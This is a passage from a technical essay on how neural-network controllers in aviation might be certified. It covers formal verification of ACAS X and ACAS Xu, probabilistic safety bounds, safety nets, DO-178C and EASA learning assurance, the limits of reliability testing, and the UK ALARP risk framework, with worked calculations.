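The 35 counterexamples were due to a problem with the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it when the intruder is far away, which the researchers judged acceptable. The other counterexample was a real fault. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network should have chosen "weak left" or "clear of conflict", but for one input its choice was neither and differed from the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

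They also searched for small input changes that an attacker could exploit. Around three of five arbitrarily chosen points, no change of up to 0.1 in each input altered the advice. Around the other two, the tool found a change of at most 0.05 that altered it. These results apply only near the chosen points, and they could prove robustness over all inputs only for small networks.

The properties concern one piece of advice at a time. A proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead doesn't establish that the recommended turn avoids a collision. *Reluplex* also used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The tool monitored the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but this does not strictly guarantee that the results are sound.

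### Proving when ACAS X advice is safe

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) studied the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, which advises pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. For each advisory, they calculated a safe region of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near mid-air collision.

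The proof for the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" starts with the lowest path that a compliant pilot could fly, allowing for a delayed reaction and then a minimum acceleration. Every other compliant path is at least as high, so the aircraft is safe if the intruder stays more than 100 feet below this lowest path whenever the two are within 500 feet horizontally. The safe regions were proved correct with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion. Engineers can reuse the formulas for later versions of ACAS X because speeds, delays and accelerations are left as symbols.

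The proof assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder's vertical speed is constant, and that the pilot reacts within a set delay. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee.

They then compared the safe regions with the advice in ACAS X's own table. They checked all 648 billion combinations of states in about eight days on a cluster of ten computers, and repeated the comparison under 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice fell outside its safe region but some other advice would have been provably safe.

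Under the strictest test, which required the first piece of advice to be safe even if it never changed, there were about 15 billion counterexamples among 196 billion states. Many were harmless, because ACAS X is designed to avoid startling pilots early and to strengthen its advice later if necessary. When the test allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumptions. The lower figure is about 0.005% of the table, so 10,000 random draws from the table would miss all of those states about 61% of the time. Some of the remaining counterexamples may still be false alarms, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

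In one counterexample, ACAS X's own advice leads to a near mid-air collision unless it is later corrected. The aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If nobody reacts, the aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder 20 seconds later. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off after gaining about 70 feet, and the intruder descends to within about 30 feet of its altitude.

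The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was already fixing it. The clearest faults from both verification projects were therefore ones that simulation could also find. Proof had the advantage of ruling out counterexamples altogether for some properties. It also produced difficult cases, which Jeannin and colleagues passed to the ACAS X designers for further testing. The FAA sponsored their work, but proof helped to debug the system, while simulated encounters supported its acceptance.

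Their comparison with the table was also a test, even though its pass criterion came from a proof. They checked only the table's entries, but ACAS X interpolates between them. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only its model, its limits on disturbances and its specification. In the Überlingen collision, one crew did the opposite of what its collision avoidance system advised. A theorem that assumes pilots comply would not have prevented that accident, even though the theorem would still be true. Engineers can also write the wrong specification, as the 35 acceptable "failures" of the ACAS Xu networks show. A specification that permits something dangerous is worse than one that forbids something acceptable, because the tool then reports success.

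The disturbance limits are the hardest to defend. Limits that are too narrow exclude events that may happen, but almost no useful system passes if they include everything physically possible. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about aircraft that can accelerate in any way within wide limits. Some sequence of accelerations will probably cause a collision, and a yes-or-no analysis will then class the system as unsafe however unlikely that sequence is. The engineer has to exclude some disturbances as too improbable to matter, as Lin and colleagues did when they set limits on TaxiNet's errors from test images. Many worst-case proofs therefore depend on a judgement about probability, which is easier to overlook there than in a claim that states its ε.

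Step-by-step calculations also get looser over long horizons, as in the runway example. A delivery robot may work for hours, and such a calculation will usually become too loose long before the shift ends, so the robot's engineers need a set of states that it provably never leaves.

Worst-case proof is harder still for systems that use cameras. The informed splitting method that Katz and colleagues use evaluates the network at every corner of a cell. A cell has 16 corners with four inputs but would have about 3 × 10³⁸ with TaxiNet's 128 pixels, and they accept that their method will not scale to images. Faster computers would not solve the other problem, which is specifying the images that a proof should cover. An engineer can define "directly ahead" for ACAS Xu by distance and angle, but nobody can write an equivalent rule that picks out every image of a runway seen from two metres left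 of the centreline, in every possible combination of weather, paint and shadows. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's output, but this leaves out images that differ from it in larger and more ordinary ways.

### A proved bound on a probability

Katz and colleagues address the disturbance problem by assigning probabilities to the disturbances and proving a bound on the resulting chance of a near collision. They applied the method to open-source networks loosely modelled on ACAS X's vertical advice. In their model, the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. The pilot's aircraft responds to the previous second's advice. After an advisory to climb or descend, it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

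The calculation divides the states into cells, and a verification tool finds every piece of advice that the network could give within each cell. Cells that represent a near collision get a probability of 1. The calculation works outwards from these, using

P(c) = max over a of Σᵢ pᵢ × Mᵢ(a)

Here P(c) is the bound for cell c, a is any advice the network might give there, and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations. Mᵢ(a) is the highest bound among the cells the aircraft could then reach. Suppose three combinations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells the aircraft could reach under them have bounds of 0.02, 0.10 and 0. The bound for that advice is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04. If the network might also give advice with a bound of 0.06, the cell takes the higher bound, 0.06.

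Taking the worst case at each step keeps the bound sound but can make it useless. In a simplified version where the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second, the first calculation gave a maximum probability of 1.0 for encounters starting 40 seconds before the aircraft came close horizontally. Katz and colleagues then split the cells whose possible successors had very different bounds. This reduced the maximum to 0.0305, and a further refinement reduced it to 0.0268. The number of cells rose from 340,000 to 12 million.

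For the full model, they proved that the probability is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds out. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is roughly 660 feet below. From level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Estimates from 1,000 random simulations at various points followed the same pattern and never exceeded the proved bounds.

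Unlike a sampled estimate of 6%, the bound has no β, because it doesn't depend on which encounters a test campaign drew. It also applies to each starting state separately, so averaging cannot hide an unsafe region. If a daily route began in such a region, 40 seconds from the intruder, the bound would cover that route too. This answers the hidden-region objection, provided that the model is right.

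The probabilities of the accelerations are still assumptions. Katz and colleagues describe their pilot model as conservative, but someone would have to compare it with how pilots actually respond. The bound also doesn't cover an intruder that is trying to collide, because such an intruder would not choose its accelerations at random. And 6% is far from a figure that a certifier might accept, even though it applies to the worst starting state of an encounter and not to an average flight hour. Katz and colleagues expect that more computing power could tighten the bound.

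### Safety nets

A safety net combines a neural network with a conventional table and uses the network only where engineers have checked its answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 design that divided part of ACAS Xu's input space into 304,000 boxes. Verification tools tried to prove that the network's advice agreed with the original table throughout each box. If they could not, the system stored the table's entries for that box and used them instead of the network.

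The August 2026 study, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses a simpler check. The researchers trained networks to reproduce the tables of two open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice. They ran every grid point in the tables through the networks and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point, looks for a stored correction, and uses the network if there isn't one. A worse network needs a larger table of corrections, but the combined answer is right at every grid point.

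| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points on which the network alone is right (average) | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best. Both systems returned a result in under 50 microseconds on a desktop processor, well within the one second between ACAS X updates. Christensen and colleagues compare the memory totals with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need, and with the 512 MB available in a recent flight management computer.

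The memory comparison makes the method look better than it should because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real systems. They have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points, so an ordinary array with one byte of advice per point would take up roughly 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets. Christensen and colleagues suggest a more compact format that would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. The saving could matter more for the real ACAS X, whose full tables are far larger, but the researchers caution against treating their sizes as estimates for a certified system.

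EASA expects developers of learned components to provide learning assurance, meaning planned activities that justify confidence in a trained model and its data. To meet one objective, developers have to give a limit on how much worse the model will perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A safety net has no gap between the two because its developers have checked every input that can reach the network after rounding. Christensen and colleagues conclude that their design satisfies this and several other EASA objectives by construction, but this is still a research proposal, and EASA has not approved a product on that basis.

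The safety nets guarantee agreement with the table at its grid points. The 2021 design covered continuous regions, while the newer one relies on rounding. Because the original ACAS X interpolates between entries, the newer design's advice between grid points can differ from that of the system it replaces. A safety net would also reproduce the table's mistakes, including the "do not climb" advice that Jeannin and colleagues found, if the table contained it.

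The method needs a complete and trusted reference for the right answer. Collision avoidance has one because engineers calculated the table before they trained the network. TaxiNet has no such table for its images, and nobody could label every possible picture to make one. Safety nets therefore suit networks that compress a known function, but offer little when developers use a network because they cannot write the function down.

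### What EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded

EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace have jointly studied formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques behind these proofs. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) is the resulting study, not an approval. It covers the robustness of learned models and, according to EASA, the agency's learning assurance objectives on the stability of the training algorithm and the trained model. According to slides by Cofer (2023), Collins wanted formal methods to become an anticipated means of compliance for some of these objectives, meaning a method that EASA expects applicants to be able to use as evidence.

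EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, which describes the follow-up research project MLEAP, credits ForMuLA with identifying formal methods as an efficient way to meet certification objectives. But EASA and Collins Aerospace found that the tools needed further development before they could handle enough kinds and sizes of learned model. They left models with high-dimensional inputs, including camera-based networks, to future research.

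The study's example network estimates a component's remaining useful life and does not steer an aircraft, so the study provides some support for proving properties of a network but much less for proving that a closed loop is safe. It also used statistical tests, which compared the durations of flight phases with expected distributions to check whether the data matched the intended operating conditions (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*). These tests could reject data that looked like a good match, and they were less reliable with small samples. MLEAP went on to study data representativeness and robustness, with drone collision avoidance as one of its three test cases. EASA is using MLEAP's findings to develop rules for machine learning in aviation.

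## The case for judging the development process instead of a failure rate

Certifiers already approve airliner software that nobody has proved correct and whose failure rate nobody has measured. They do this by examining how the developer specified, wrote and checked it. Engineers who would treat learned controllers the same way argue that no test campaign can show that a controller meets the failure rates required in aviation.

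### Numbers for hardware, levels for software

The FAA limits how often an aircraft's systems may fail, and the limit depends on how severe the consequences would be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular, gives the current figures. It covers section 25.1309 of the rules for large aeroplanes, which *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended. Each severity class also has a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously the developer must work.

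| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The figures are orders of magnitude, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit in the two most severe classes. Regulators derived the last figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, from past accident rates. Aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

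The FAA does not approve a system on a calculation alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, and uses calculations to supplement engineering judgement.

Engineers can show that hardware has a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour by combining failure rates they can measure. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can multiply the rates because pumps wear out at different times, but copies of a program have the same faults and can fail together.

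The FAA defines a failure as an event that stops a component from working as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures, but they "are not considered to be failures". The previous circular, from 1988, stated that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remained after development. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA now lets applicants use development assurance, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors.

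In a reply to comments on a proposed change to its guidance, EASA explained that, for development errors, it translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. Airbus had objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective. EASA accepted the comment only in part and maintained that the applicant has to meet that level of confidence.

RTCA's standard DO-178C gives the details for software. It has 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. Developers must trace code to requirements, review both, and at the higher levels have someone independent check much of the work. At Level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "extend the spoilers if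 the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is closed", that takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true.

Engineers learn little about a neural network from these test criteria. A short program can run the whole network by repeating the same multiplications and additions, so running it on a few images may execute every statement. The network's behaviour comes from thousands of learned numbers, and no statement in the program corresponds to a rule such as "ignore painted markings beside the centreline".

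DO-178C assigns no failure rate to any software level, and safety engineers may not infer one from a level. RTCA also declined to give guidance on models that predict software reliability from development data, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). By contrast, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its highest safety level, though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

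### Why testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹

One objection to software failure rates is that a program doesn't wear out, so it is simply right or wrong. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accepted that software faults are present from the start but pointed out that the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. A faulty program therefore fails at random times, and its failures do have a rate. If the program handles K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of a failure within t hours is

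P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ pKt

A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in ten hours. To keep the chance of a failure in those ten hours at or below 10⁻⁹, the program can fail on at most about one input in 360 trillion.

The zero-failure rule from the first section gives the test time needed to show a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. A program with exactly that rate runs for T hours without failing with probability e^(−T/10⁹). For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so T must be at least 10⁹ × ln 20, or about 3 billion hours. That is about 340,000 years without a failure. Running 1,000 copies day and night would shorten the test to about 340 years, but the test would have to start again after any change to the program. Butler and Finelli's example takes 1.1 million years because they allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a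 whole ten-hour flight and calculate the expected time to the first failure.

Faster computers change part of this argument. A thousand machines, each simulating flights at 1,000 times real speed, could get through 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply to real flights only if the simulator reproduced situations that occur once in a billion hours, in the right proportions. Each output also has to be checked. An automatic checker that never erred would greatly reduce the need for the program under test, and Butler and Finelli expected checking to make tests slower than real operation.

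Developers could instead extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. Reliability growth models use the increasing time between failures to predict the repaired program's reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, removing six bugs had lowered the failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. According to the model, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight control target. Finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

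Separate teams could also write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 1%.

It is hard to defend the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, because people tend to make similar mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli showed why nobody could establish independence at the required level. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occurred once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing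 would probably reveal no coincident failure. Engineers might then assume independence and claim a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which would be several hundred times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which probabilities express degrees of belief. Someone who begins with no strong opinion about the failure rate and sees T hours without a failure should believe that the program will survive another t hours with probability

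T / (T + t)

After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of running another 10,000 without a failure is one in two. The chance of a failure in the next hour is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹. Anyone who claims to have met that target after those tests must have been almost convinced of it before testing began. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

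Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Society could accept higher failure rates that engineers can measure, or it could stop requiring experimental proof of lower ones. Aviation chose the second option for software.

### The missing link between process and failure rate

The infeasibility argument also weakens the case for judging the process, because if nobody can measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, nobody can check that Level A software achieves it. Butler and Finelli accepted that this limit applies to the methods they compared. Experiments can show whether formal verification works better than multiple software versions at moderate failure rates, but at the lowest rates the choice depends on extrapolation or on arguments without experimental support.

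A careful process removes faults that random tests would probably miss. A reviewer who notices that the program divides by zero at an unusual latitude can have the fault corrected without knowing how often aircraft fly there. But reviewers can't infer from the number of faults they remove how many remain, or how often those will cause a failure. Certified software has rarely caused accidents in airline service, which provides some reassurance. That record comes mostly from conventional programs with readable code, so it is weak evidence about neural networks.

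A process can also confirm that software meets its requirements when those requirements are wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of wrong readings from one sensor. The software met its requirements, but they allowed a single sensor to activate it, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem faster than they did. Congress later told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the agency did so in its 2024 circular.

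Developers are supposed to validate requirements as well as code, so these accidents were failures of process too. They show why a certifier has to examine the content of the safety argument and can't rely on completed paperwork.

### Putting process evidence into a probability

Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to combine judging the development process with estimating a failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others have developed it since. Assessors state how confident the process evidence makes them in a specific claim, such as that the program has no dangerous faults. They then combine that confidence with the record of failure-free operation, using the least favourable assumption wherever they have no opinion.

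Suppose reviews and proofs have made the assessors 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, but they want to be 95% sure that its rate of dangerous failures is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

1. The other 10% of their belief covers faulty programs. A program that failed often would soon reveal itself, so the least favourable assumption puts the whole 10% just above 10⁻⁹, where faults are hardest to notice.
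2. A fault-free program always survives T hours of operation. A program with a rate just above 10⁻⁹ survives with a probability of about e^(−T/10⁹).
3. By Bayes' rule, after T failure-free hours the assessors should believe that the program meets the limit with a probability of at least 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−T/10⁹)).
4. This reaches 0.95 when T is about 750 million hours, or 85,000 years.

Good process evidence has cut the required test time to a quarter, but that is still far too long to be practical. The method is more useful for moderate targets. For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same calculation gives 750,000 hours of testing, which 100 machines running continuously could complete in about ten months. The saving is only a rough comparison, because the 95% here is a degree of belief, which is different from the confidence in the zero-failure rule.

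The result is very sensitive to the initial belief. Assessors who start out 95% sure that the program is fault-free need no operating experience. The calculation doesn't show why completing the Level A objectives should make someone 90% sure instead of 70%, so the link between process and failure rate is still missing. But the assessors have to state their initial belief as a number, and a certifier can ask them to defend it. A single dangerous failure also destroys the argument, because it proves that the program was not fault-free and the least favourable assumption puts all the remaining belief on failure rates above the limit.

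The belief that a neural network is "free of dangerous faults" is a doubtful starting point, because developers expect a trained network to be wrong on some images. Assessors could start instead from the belief that its error rate is below some small number, but they would need evidence for that number.

### Limits on claims about nuclear software

UK nuclear regulators accept failure probabilities for software, but they limit how low a claim can go. They have long treated about one failure in 10,000 demands as the practical limit for a single computer-based protection system. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs the system to act, usually by shutting the reactor down. The computer-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands.

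Engineers can test to a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli recognised that testing can be feasible for programs that rarely receive inputs. They calculated that testing a program with one input a day to their target would take 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They left such programs aside because flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second.

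A limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand can still give very low accident rates. If a reactor needs its protection system once a year, the system will fail to respond about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Sizewell B also has a secondary protection system that uses magnetic logic instead of computers, so the two systems cannot share a software fault. Their designers could still have made the same mistake about how the reactor behaves.

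The nuclear approach would suit some learned components better than others. A network that triggers an emergency stop a few times a year resembles a protection system, and its developers could test it on realistic demands. A network that steers an aircraft many times a second is unlike a protection system, and its developers would need a separate safety function that works without the network, so that they could make a weaker reliability claim for the network.

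### Overarching Properties

DO-178C is not compulsory. In EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the agency accepts it as one way to comply with the rules, and an applicant may propose another that ensures an equivalent level of software safety. The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as the basis for such an alternative, particularly for software such as neural networks that existing standards don't suit. Holloway, a NASA researcher, defined the three properties in 2019:

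- Intent: the behaviour that the developer has specified is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

For each property, an applicant must write a structured argument with a main claim and a set of premises, and support each premise with evidence. MCAS would have failed on intent, because its specified behaviour was not what pilots and passengers needed. Innocuity is meant to catch problems such as leftover code that no requirement mentions but that could still run in flight.

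Neural networks fit this scheme better than they fit DO-178C, because the certifier judges an argument instead of counting completed objectives. But innocuity is still hard to show, because engineers can't identify the parts of a network that no requirement needs, as they usually can in a conventional program.

### A hypothetical runway-alignment network at the highest level

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, GE researchers Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply the three properties to a neural network at Level A. They had earlier tried the approach on a Level D system, whose failure would have only minor consequences, and wanted a harder test. The FAA sponsored the study and published it in July 2026, but according to a notice in the report, it is not FAA policy and its findings don't necessarily represent the agency's views.

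The researchers imagined a system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway centreline after touchdown. Cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing each feed a separate perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter should reject pictures unlike the training data, and the network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from the rest. A flight management system combines the three estimates and commands the autopilot. One version has a pilot who can override the system, while the other has nobody to intervene. Failure could be catastrophic in both, so they assigned the system to Level A.

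The network is a close relative of TaxiNet and uses the same kind of small simulated images, all taken on one runway by a camera on the right wing. Paul and colleagues compared networks trained in different lighting. The one they chose had learned from 179,327 images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. Its test error was:

| Test images | Mean squared error |
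|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The training set contained about 45,000 images for each condition, so a shortage of night images doesn't explain the high error at night. A network trained only on night images did worse at night, with an error of 21.6. Small grey pictures of a dark runway may contain too little information. The measure combines errors in position and heading, so it doesn't show how far the aircraft would drift, and the study includes no closed-loop test. Averaging would hide the high error at night, because the mean across all four conditions is about 6.4, less than half the night figure.

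The researchers then worked down from the aircraft to the network to identify failure conditions. The aircraft can lose its lateral steering or steer wrongly, and both are catastrophic. Causes include the loss of data from all the perception units and misleading combined output from them. For the network, the researchers give two examples of failures, which they say are not a complete list. In a robustness failure, the network gives a wrong answer because of ordinary noise or distortion that was missing from the training data. The other failure involves inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, perhaps because someone has recalibrated a camera. The filter rejects these inputs, so the network produces no answer. A missing answer is safer than a wrong one only if the rest of the system can cope without it.

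To address robustness, the researchers require the training data to include every known non-adversarial variation that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. This requirement does not cover unknown variations. The researchers rely on the other two cameras when the estimate from an ordinary image is wrong. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would take ten seconds of a landing roll at one image a second, the rate at which the training pictures were taken.

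The redundancy works only if the three units rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each gives a dangerously wrong estimate in one landing in 1,000. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in about three landings in a million. If darkness causes all the errors, the three units may be wrong together in one landing in 1,000, and they may also agree, in which case the system gives no warning. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiple program versions is stronger here, because the three networks would have the same task and probably similar training data. Paul and colleagues present the three units as a simple, hypothetical example and don't claim to have shown that the errors are independent.

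Their argument for innocuity has a similar gap. It requires the developer to identify every failure condition of the network component and mitigate each one, either in the component or downstream. If the list is complete, no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact. But the researchers acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems, and that a network could always receive an ordinary input it handles wrongly.

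Such a mistake also doesn't clearly fit either of the two categories in the FAA's circular. Nothing has broken, so there is no hardware failure with a measured rate. Some wrong answers are normal for a trained network, so the mistake isn't necessarily a development error that a better process would have removed. Paul and colleagues treat any network behaviour that can lead to a failure at a higher level as a failure condition, even if it is "acceptable" behaviour for the network.

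That is a sensible choice for safety, but a designer who knows that the network will sometimes be wrong has to know how often before deciding how much protection the rest of the aircraft must provide. Development assurance was supposed to avoid that question. The same question arises in EASA's learning assurance, which a later section describes. Paul and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions, how to detect a network's failures during operation, and how to assign a network a failure probability like those of conventional sensors.

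## The case for tolerating a residual risk that is as low as reasonably practicable

A designer who knows that a network will sometimes be wrong has to decide when to stop making the system safer. Under British safety law, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Society can then tolerate the remaining risk if it is below an upper limit. This approach requires neither a proof nor a single pass mark.

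### From a coal mine to nuclear power

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road that miners travelled along. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the failure. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if that sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so one that slightly outweighs the risk is not enough. Doubtful cases also go against the owner, who carries the burden of proof.

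The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended this test to most work in Great Britain, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces it. HSE first explained how it weighs risks in a document on nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, had recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations is tolerable for workers and the public. HSE responded in February 1988 with the first version of "Tolerability of Risk", which compared nuclear risks with other risks and described the measures and standards used to reduce them. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to all the hazards HSE regulates. HSE still relies on it and describes its principles as unaltered. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change those principles.

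### Three regions of risk

The framework divides risks into three regions, with boundaries that depend on one person's chance of being killed in a year:

| Region | Annual risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
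| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is ALARP and someone reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE doesn't usually ask for more, although cheap and effective measures remain a duty |

A risk is "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit and trusts that somebody is controlling it properly, even if some people would not agree to take it.

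HSE calls the figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. A company can't defend a risk of 1 in 2,000 just by saying it is below the limit.

The framework combines three ways of thinking about risk. The upper limit protects each individual, however much everyone else benefits. Below that limit, the comparison of costs and benefits matters most. At every level of risk, HSE also expects employers to follow established good practice, whatever their risk estimates show. If good practice is to guard a machine's moving parts, the guard has to be there even if the machine runs for only five minutes a day.

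According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, good practice is enough to settle the great majority of cases without calculation. Formal analysis is for situations that are high-hazard, complex or novel, and a learned controller that works near people is often all three.

### How gross is gross?

The calculation needs a price for safety. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. This figure values small reductions in risk, not a particular person's life. It means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people would together pay about £1 million to prevent one expected death.

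A safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost exceeds its benefit multiplied by a disproportion factor. Neither HSE nor the courts have fixed this factor. As a starting point, HSE's nuclear inspectors have used a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a factor above 10 as unlikely.

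### A fleet of 1,000 machines

Suppose a company operates 1,000 machines with learned controllers. Each runs for 2,000 hours a year with one worker beside it the whole time, and the machines cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour.

1. The fleet runs for 1,000 × 2,000 = 2 million hours a year.
2. It causes 2,000,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years.
3. Each worker's annual risk of death is 2,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.

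This risk is in the tolerable region for workers, although it is about 2.6 times the agricultural rate in 1999/2000. If the person beside each machine were a member of the public, it would be twice the limit, and the company could not justify it with a cost calculation.

Suppose a better emergency stop would halve the risk, preventing 0.1 deaths a year, or one over ten years. HSE valued preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so the ten-year benefit would be about £1,340 per machine. Discounting future benefits at 1.5% a year, the rate HSE uses for safety, lowers the total benefit to about £1.23 million. Including any injuries the stop prevents would raise it.

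If we ignore discounting and injuries, a disproportion factor of 3 raises the spending limit to about £4 million. If the stop costs £3 million for the whole fleet, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company still has to fit it. Under the autoland rules, an applicant who meets the 10⁻⁶ limit has met that criterion, whereas under ALARP a company already below the upper limit still has to reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable.

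### The same fleet with weaker evidence

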